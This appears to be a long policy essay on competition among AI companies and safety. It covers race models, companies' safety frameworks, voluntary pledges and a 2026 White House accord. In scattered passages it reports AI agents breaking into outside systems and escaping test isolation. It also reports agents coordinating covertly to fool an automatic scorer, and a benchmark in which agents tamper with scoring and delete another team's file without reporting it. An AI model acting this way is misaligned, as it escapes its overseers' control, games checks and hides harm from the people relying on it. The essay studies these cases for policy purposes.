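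Actual releases fall far short of full, immediate publication. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and one that publishes only some of its work can still race with what it withholds. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign developers can read what domestic companies publish. It treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it does not count the harm that criminals or hostile states might do with published methods. Chip controls are meant to protect the lead over authoritarian countries, and full publication would give that lead away.

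The AI Futures Project applies the same idea on a smaller scale by proposing that companies publish the work they do with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used that computing power to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Regulators would then not have to decide which research counts as safety work, a distinction even researchers find hard to make. The group would start with a 5% minimum and raise it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement was producing little besides safety research.

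### When a weak safety rule makes products less safe

A rule can also do harm if it binds the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the developer of a general-purpose AI and a specialist, such as a health care provider or a law firm, that adapts the AI for its own field. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance, and each pays for its own improvements.

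In the paper's basic example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and an improvement costs the square of its size. The developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Suppose a law then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. The product already exceeds that minimum, but the developer can now leave all the safety work to the specialist. Before the law, the developer earned 0.1875 from safety, which is half of 0.5, minus a cost of 0.0625. If it does nothing and the specialist brings the product up to the minimum, it earns half of 0.4, or 0.2. The developer earns more by doing nothing, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

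Minimum standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's earnings from it rise to 0.25. Neither would do this voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half the revenue.

The harmful result occurs only if the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone and the developer keeps its share of the revenue regardless. The model has only one developer, so it does not include a race. It still matters for designing a common legal framework, because in it a weak minimum standard for the companies that use the developer's AI can backfire, while a minimum standard for the developer alone never does.

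### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which a minimum safety standard does not backfire. A developer sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The firms bear the cost of such accidents, so they will pay more for a safer AI. They negotiate the price after the developer has done its safety work, so a developer that leaves the work to its customers gets a lower price. A minimum standard makes the AI safer if it is set above the existing level of safety, and otherwise has no effect.

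The agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because fewer accidents help each agency take business from the others. The developer may invest too little, because its work benefits every customer but it has to bargain for its share of the gain.

Tsoy compares several remedies. Audits that enforce a minimum standard improve safety, but overly strict ones can drive the developer out of the market. Larger fines for accidents also improve safety, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies can raise both safety and profits at public expense, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

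All of this assumes perfect enforcement and, more importantly, that the buyer pays when something goes wrong. Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

### The race to release first

Choi and colleagues study two companies that each choose whether to release a product immediately or spend one period testing it. Suppose the technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a company alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 1 from an unsafe one, and the first to release keeps 80% of the market. An immediate release then loses 0.10 on average in the first period, which a perfect test would avoid.

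Being first is worth 0.06 on average if the two products' risks are unrelated, and 0.135 if both products rest on the same technology, so that either both are safe or neither is. It is worth more in the second case because a company with a safe product is then certain to have a rival to keep out. At 0.135, the advantage outweighs the first-period loss, and both companies release without testing. At 0.06, both may wait, but both may also rush for fear of missing out, since companies that release together split that loss. When tests are unreliable, each may instead wait to learn from the other's release.

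The paper also calculates how much of the harm a company should pay for. If consumers gain twice as much from a safe product as the company does, it should pay for a third, because full liability would deter some releases that are worth the risk. This rule would align the companies' joint interest with the public's, but each company would still want to release first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for regulating releases directly and for public support of open models, which would make being first less valuable. But open models could also make matters worse if many companies built on the same one and shared its flaws.

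The results depend on the advantage of being first, and also on the assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period with no further harm. This assumption is plausible for a faulty chatbot but much less plausible for a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

### Where the models agree

In all four models, companies that decide separately can end up worse off than if they had acted as a group, and a well-designed rule can help them. But none of the models shows that every rule would help. In Gan's model, a safety quota loses some of its effect because companies race faster in response, and in the model of Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule on the wrong company reduces safety.

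The disagreement about whether the market provides enough safety comes mainly from different assumptions about who suffers the harm. Tsoy assumes that buyers are harmed by accidents, so companies competing for their business have a reason to be careful. In Gan's model, a catastrophe would harm all the companies, and each ignores most of the danger it adds. Both can be true of the same company, which may work hard to stop its model from insulting customers but do too little to avoid losing control of it.

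Gan's results also differ from those of the earlier race models on the effect of the number of competitors. With two companies instead of three, Gan's racers put only 11% of their computing power into research and the risk falls to 53%. With four companies, the risk rises to 81%. The risk grows with the number of companies because each additional one is another rival to take the prize from. This fits the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation is dangerous, but conflicts with Polborn's finding that two competitors can be the worst number.

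The most important disagreement for policy is whether companies could slow down without a law. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot respond if a rival cheats, so a voluntary pledge is bound to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see and respond to each other's moves, so they can keep to a slower pace without a law when the danger is high. Real companies fall between the two, because they can respond to one another but cannot easily see each other's unreleased models.

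## Has competition made AI companies less careful?

Nobody can observe how careful OpenAI or Google would have been without rivals, so the evidence has to come from changes in what the companies do and the reasons they give. Such changes include shorter testing before a release, late or missing safety reports, and weakened promises. Any of these is much better evidence if the company or its staff name rivals as the reason than if it merely happened as competition intensified.

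### Shorter tests and a late report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. The news site The Decoder mentioned these reports a few days later, when OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and how it responds when it finds them.

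OpenAI gave a technical reason for changing its tests. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often and with less training, so it needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, follow mainly when an internal safety group wants more evidence.

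A shorter test can be as good as a longer one if it is automated, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. But automated tests check only for dangers their designers expected. OpenAI also chose to release improvements about as fast as it could make them, and its rivals probably influenced that choice. The reports are moderately good evidence because people close to the tests named competition as the cause. However, those people spoke anonymously, and OpenAI said it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

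Google's delay in publishing a safety report the same spring is weaker evidence. The company opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but published its model card, a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, about three weeks later. Until then, people could use the model but could not read how Google had tested it. A late report does not mean that the tests were late or poor, however, and Google explained that it regarded the release as experimental, without mentioning rivals.

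### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2025 Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with abilities that OpenAI classes as High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. A High ability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping a novice to make a known biological weapon. A Critical ability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

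OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It may then adjust its own requirements only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It added the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the same conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism despite these conditions.

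The clause has some merit, because once criminals can get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company's refusal protects the public less. But the requirement to be more protective than the rival is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards. If every careful company adopted the same clause, the least careful company could set the standard for all of them, much as in Polborn's model. The condition about overall risk offers better protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

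Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models that have reached the same level when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework therefore shows that OpenAI is prepared to take rivals' carelessness into account, but not that it has lowered a safeguard for that reason.

The update relaxed another rule for reasons unrelated to competition. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework and left it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. Attributing every relaxed rule to competition would overstate its effect.

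Anthropic is the clearest case of a company weakening a promise because of its rivals. In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

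Anthropic also added commitments in the new version, including regular public reports on risk. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the 2023 promise, which depended on whether Anthropic had put particular safeguards in place, this one depends on the company's own beliefs. The change shows that competition weakened a commitment, but it does not show that Anthropic has since trained a model it would previously have held back.

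### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, though no law required it to. The first slowdown came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

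On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

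OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These are substantial burdens for a company racing its competitors. OpenAI had still launched Astra by September 11, at most five weeks after announcing that Astra might have Critical abilities.

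The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

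The pauses are good evidence that competition does not force a leading company to keep going whatever happens. But one lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, while even the modest slowdown in Gan's model lasts a year. Each pause also followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore, and the company had reasons other than caution to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, researchers were resigning and computing power was so short that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

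The August statement also shows that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered all training and testing in which models could use tools. It extended the monitoring within weeks of the break-in, so it could probably have done so earlier. Competition may explain why it did not, but OpenAI's account suggests that it misjudged where the danger lay.

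Companies have also limited who can use some of their models. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it, and sells the general public a version with stronger safeguards. In October 2026, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Such limits reduce revenue somewhat and make misuse harder but, like a rule on release, do little to slow the developer's own research.

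### How quickly does good practice spread?

Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A company that cares about such confidence has a commercial reason to be careful, and the race to the top depends on such reasons.

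Amodei expects good practice to spread in other ways besides recruitment. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk can help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He says customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. He names no companies or practices in his account of recruitment, so outsiders cannot check it.

Safety frameworks allow a better test because their publication dates are known. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, Google DeepMind eight months after and Meta about seventeen months after. xAI published a draft in the same month as Meta and a final version in August 2025, almost two years after Anthropic's.

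OpenAI responded quickly enough to suggest that it was copying a competitor. Meta and xAI were probably meeting a deadline instead. They had promised governments that they would publish frameworks before a summit in February 2025, and both published them that month. Pressure from recruits and customers may have contributed, but it explains the timing less well.

The frameworks' contents give clearer evidence of copying. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Companies therefore do adopt good ideas from competitors, even from a latecomer. But seventeen months is almost as long as the dangerous period in Gan's racing scenario, so a precaution that spreads this slowly could reach some companies too late. Publishing a framework is also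 much easier than following a demanding one.

### Comparing the companies' models

If the leading AI companies face similar competition, differences in how careful they are suggest how much freedom that competition leaves them. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

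Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios set in 11 computing environments. It repeated each variant five times, recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averaged the results over the scenarios. Some of the scores are:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
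| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between scores mean little, since Faisal reports that the true cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst scores is far too large to be chance. Competition does not force every company to sell agents that cheat often, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete as hard as anyone and have the seven best scores. A company's general attitude to safety does not explain all the variation either, because Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

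Claude Opus 5.5 also cheats less often than Claude Opus 5, so on this measure Anthropic's models improved while competition intensified. Customers have a reason to want this, because an agent that cheats has not done its job. The public benefits too. Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

The ranking differs on other tests, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in the material an agent reads. Companies have also done some work that mainly protects strangers, such as building safeguards against giving help with chemical weapons. When Gray Swan tried to get such help, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon, though the safeguards weakened under sustained attack.

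The tracker measures how finished models behave, not how much effort went into making them safe or how carefully the company handled them before release. OpenAI had the best score on cheating a few months after its agents escaped from a test. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, grades the companies themselves. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, independent experts judged the companies' policies and conduct from public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. These grades predate the changes of 2026. They also depend on what the companies disclose, so a company may score higher for being open as well as for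 being careful. Like Gray Swan's results, the grades show that companies under similar pressure behave differently, but they don't show how any company would behave without that pressure.

### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see one another's answers and may then revise their own.

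If companies and governments took no additional measures against the risks of AI, the experts expected competitive dynamics to be among the most harmful of the 24 risks. They rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, the same as for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance (uncertainty range 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

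With practical countermeasures in place, the experts no longer put competitive dynamics among the five risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they still put its chance above 5%. They therefore seem to think that policy can reduce the danger from competition, which is encouraging for supporters of a common legal framework. They also judged that AI users and the general public were the most exposed to AI risks overall, while developers and public authorities were the most responsible for addressing them, which is the externality that the race models describe.

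The study does not show whether competition has already made companies less careful. The experts were given a definition that described a race as raising the risk of releasing unsafe systems, so it assumed the effect in question. The definition covered rivalry between companies and also between states, which a rule binding only domestic companies would leave in place. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

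### Why the cause is hard to establish

A company may hurry because investors expect growth, because its managers think the danger is small, or because no particular person is responsible for checking the safeguards. Any of these could lead a company to test briefly and report late even if it had no rivals. But they are hard to separate from competition. Investors worry about growth partly because another company might take the market, and managers who need to keep up have a motive to believe that their models are safe.

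The effect of competition is hard to isolate because there is no frontier AI industry without it to compare with the real one. Comparing the present with the past does not solve the problem, because the models, the companies' revenues and the laws have changed along with the number of rivals. Comparing companies reveals more about their managers than about competition. For example, xAI and Meta were slow to publish frameworks, which fits the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that teams that are behind take more risks, but their leaders may simply think frameworks are of little use.

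A company that cuts corners only because its rivals do should welcome a common rule and largely comply with it. Regulators would need to inspect a company more closely if it cuts corners because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, since it will look for ways around the rule. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause even if its rivals did not fits the first case, and OpenAI's misjudgment about monitoring is closer to the second.

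Better evidence would come from the companies' internal records. If managers repeatedly shortened tests within days of learning that a rival was about to release a model, but fully tested similar models when they expected no rival release, competition would be the most likely cause. Experiments could also help, for example if Fernández Domingos and Han repeated their simulated race with some players who have no opponent.

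## What have voluntary agreements achieved?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals had not made the same one. When several companies make a promise together, each has less to lose by keeping it, as long as the others do too. The leading AI companies have made several such promises to governments since 2023, and none of the main ones carries a penalty for breaking it.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

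On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists commitments to new security testing, to marks that identify AI-generated sound and images, and to reports on what each system can and cannot do. The companies also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

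Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect threats from its own staff. They gave a company a point for each question where its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

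A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them. The 53% is therefore a poor measure of how often companies broke their word, but better evidence of how little outsiders could check, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises.

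The wording was also loose. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders promised little. By September the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence that a company had kept them, be tailored to the kind of company signing, and require a public report, perhaps six months later.

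The next joint promise, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was easier to check. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that companies agreed to write safety frameworks by February 2025, a deadline that probably prompted Meta and xAI to publish theirs. But each company chose its own thresholds for acting on a risk and could rewrite its framework later, as Anthropic did.

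### What makes a promise hold

A promise can hold without a court if a company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Suppose two companies face a prisoner's dilemma every quarter. They earn 3 each if both are careful and 2 each if both hurry, but a company that hurries alone earns 5. Suppose also that each company values a payoff next quarter at 90% of the same payoff now, and that if one breaks its promise to be careful, the other hurries from then on.

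A company that keeps its promise can then expect 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. One that breaks it earns 5 a quarter until its rival finds out and 2 a quarter afterwards:

| Quarters until the rival finds out | Value of breaking the promise | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 30 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 30 |
| 4 | 30.3 | 30 |

In an example with invented numbers, a company gains by cheating on an agreement if it can hide its rushed work for a year, but not if it expects to be exposed within nine months. The example shows why it matters so much whether rivals can see what a company is doing. A company can keep an unreleased model hidden for months.

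The example also assumes that the careful company retaliates. This is believable with two members but much less so with 16, because the others would have to give up an agreement that benefits them to punish one small member, and each might wait for another to react. An agreement is therefore easier to maintain among a few companies, but those few must include every company near the frontier, since in Polborn's model the least careful competitor sets the risk for all.

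A company that breaks its word may face retaliation, lose customers or staff, or prompt a government to respond with a law. All of these consequences depend on someone noticing the breach.

By these standards the 2023 commitments were weak. Too many companies signed them, including several that did not build frontier models, outsiders could not see most of the promised conduct, and there was no particular penalty for breaking a promise. The Seoul promise was easier to check, because anyone could see whether a framework existed on the day it was due, although it was much harder to see whether a company followed its framework.

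### From the July letter to the September essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. It had 1,134 signatures that day and has gained a few dozen since. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to pace automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they are not asking anyone to slow down now. They want the option to exist in case the technology advances faster than the people building it can keep up with.

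Amodei signed the letter, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The letter's request was to the government and committed no company to anything, so a developer could support it without changing its plans for its next model.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and milder incidents at other companies then made the danger harder to treat as hypothetical. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and rivals who seldom agree with him endorsed it within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for the industry to slow down, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis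 of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Nobody from Meta appears in the account.

The endorsements came close to what executives would say in a stag hunt, but they were not an agreement. The three short social media posts contained no pace, no date and no commitment whose breach anyone could detect. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the companies meant the same thing by "slow".

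The most concrete result was Amodei's commitment that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. He also asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. He called this the key step to make any promise about pace verifiable. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

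David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would prove they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The challenge is fair for measures that a company can take alone without losing much ground to competitors, such as admitting evaluators, but unfair for a long slowdown, which a company may sincerely want under a common rule and still be unable to sustain alone.

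Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether rivals may lawfully agree on a slower pace. OpenAI's pause began on September 20, eight days after the endorsements, but it was not part of any agreement.

Trump did not want a slowdown, and by September 16 the Associated Press was listing his resistance among the main obstacles to one, alongside the profit motive and competition at home and abroad. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on September 29 Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. That day he also gave the companies an alternative to pacing.

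### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from an executive order of the same day, in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. xAI had not made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had, but they did not sign the accord.

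webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the text in detail. Each company is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
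2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking was topical because three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

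The fourth layer may matter most. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about safety months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A second internal team would not have helped much if the same executives could ignore it too. A board committee that hears from the team directly can learn of warnings that executives ignore, although the directors still owe their position to the company and its shareholders.

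The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI, so in Gan's model it does little to slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also leaves each company to decide what counts as adequate control. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls if they worked as it intended.

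At first the accord had no deadlines either. On December 3, the White House published a set that it had agreed with the companies at a meeting of its AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has undertaken |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
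| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. Journalists can ask on January 1 whether Meta has an auditor and who it is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company sets its own standards, which are due in January. So far the accord has produced a timetable, and any effect on safety will come later, if at all.

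The accord's main strength is its membership. Six companies signed, including all five leading developers, and the group is small enough for each to watch the others. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and good practice, so a company that fell behind would have to face its competitors. xAI and Meta would probably have to change the most to comply with the accord, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to give evaluators the same access as an employee, which goes further than an audit. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so much of the text fits it poorly. Wang and colleagues also found this kind of poor fit in the 2023 commitments.

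The accord has mixed results on visibility, because the auditors report to the company's own board and the accord does not say that anyone else will see their findings. It is weakest on the consequences of breaking it, because Trump would have to rebuke companies whose leaders support him. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Voters may be harder to satisfy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. A company that openly broke the accord would give Congress a reason to act on those concerns.

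Trump also said he was considering a board of ten people to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it. If the board could read the auditors' reports and publish its conclusions, it would provide part of the monitoring that the 2023 commitments lacked.

Supporters and critics of regulation both found something to like in the accord. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, with other questions still unanswered.

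### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

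The Call's membership is weaker than the accord's because it lacks two of the five leading developers. Developers could hardly keep a promise to slow down or accept expensive safeguards while Google remained outside it. The words "where appropriate" also make the promise of testing almost impossible to break, because they leave open who decides when a test is appropriate.

The promise to share alerts has better prospects. A company that warns others about an incident may suffer some embarrassment, but it doesn't have to delay its next model, so its rivals gain little by staying out of the agreement. The warning can help others prevent the same failure even if Google never joins. A signatory that concealed a serious incident would also risk a victim disclosing it. Much depends on what counts as serious and how quickly companies must send the alert, and an agreement without deadlines leaves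 at least the timing open.

### The case for starting with promises

The simplest argument for pledges is that they are usually faster than legislation. The White House produced the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, and the companies are due to have auditors three months after signing. A legislature that acts before anyone knows which tests are useful may also prescribe bad ones. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see early versions of possible policies in practice.

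Pledges can also help train the people and develop the methods that a law would need. Requiring audits of frontier models is of little use if hardly anyone knows how to do them. If six companies hire auditors this winter, by next year some people will have examined a frontier developer's controls from the inside and will know what access they needed. That experience would also help with pacing, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can depend on how soon companies learn of each other's progress.

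Some pledges later become law. The companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish one. Most of them already had a framework by then, so the law added few new requirements and mainly stopped them from withdrawing their frameworks. The accord's signatories also left this option open, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

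A pledge can also take the place of a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, hoped that the commitments would prepare the way for binding rules, and the companies said they would follow them until regulation covering the same subjects took effect. Three years later the White House responded to much more capable models and a series of break-ins with another voluntary agreement. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

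Self-regulation has had very different results in the nuclear and chemical industries, so it does not necessarily fail. But the AI agreements have mostly secured steps that put a company at little competitive disadvantage, such as publishing a framework or appointing an auditor. No group of AI companies has yet promised to limit how fast it develops its models. A company would gain more from breaking that promise than from breaking any other, and the promise would need far better monitoring than any of these agreements provides.

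## May rival companies legally agree to slow down?

In the United States, frontier developers can probably share warnings and test one another's models without breaking antitrust law. Agreeing to delay releases would be much riskier, and agreeing to limit their models' capabilities would probably be illegal unless Congress permitted it. No American court has yet decided whether AI companies may slow down together, so these predictions are based on cases about engineers, boilers and cars.

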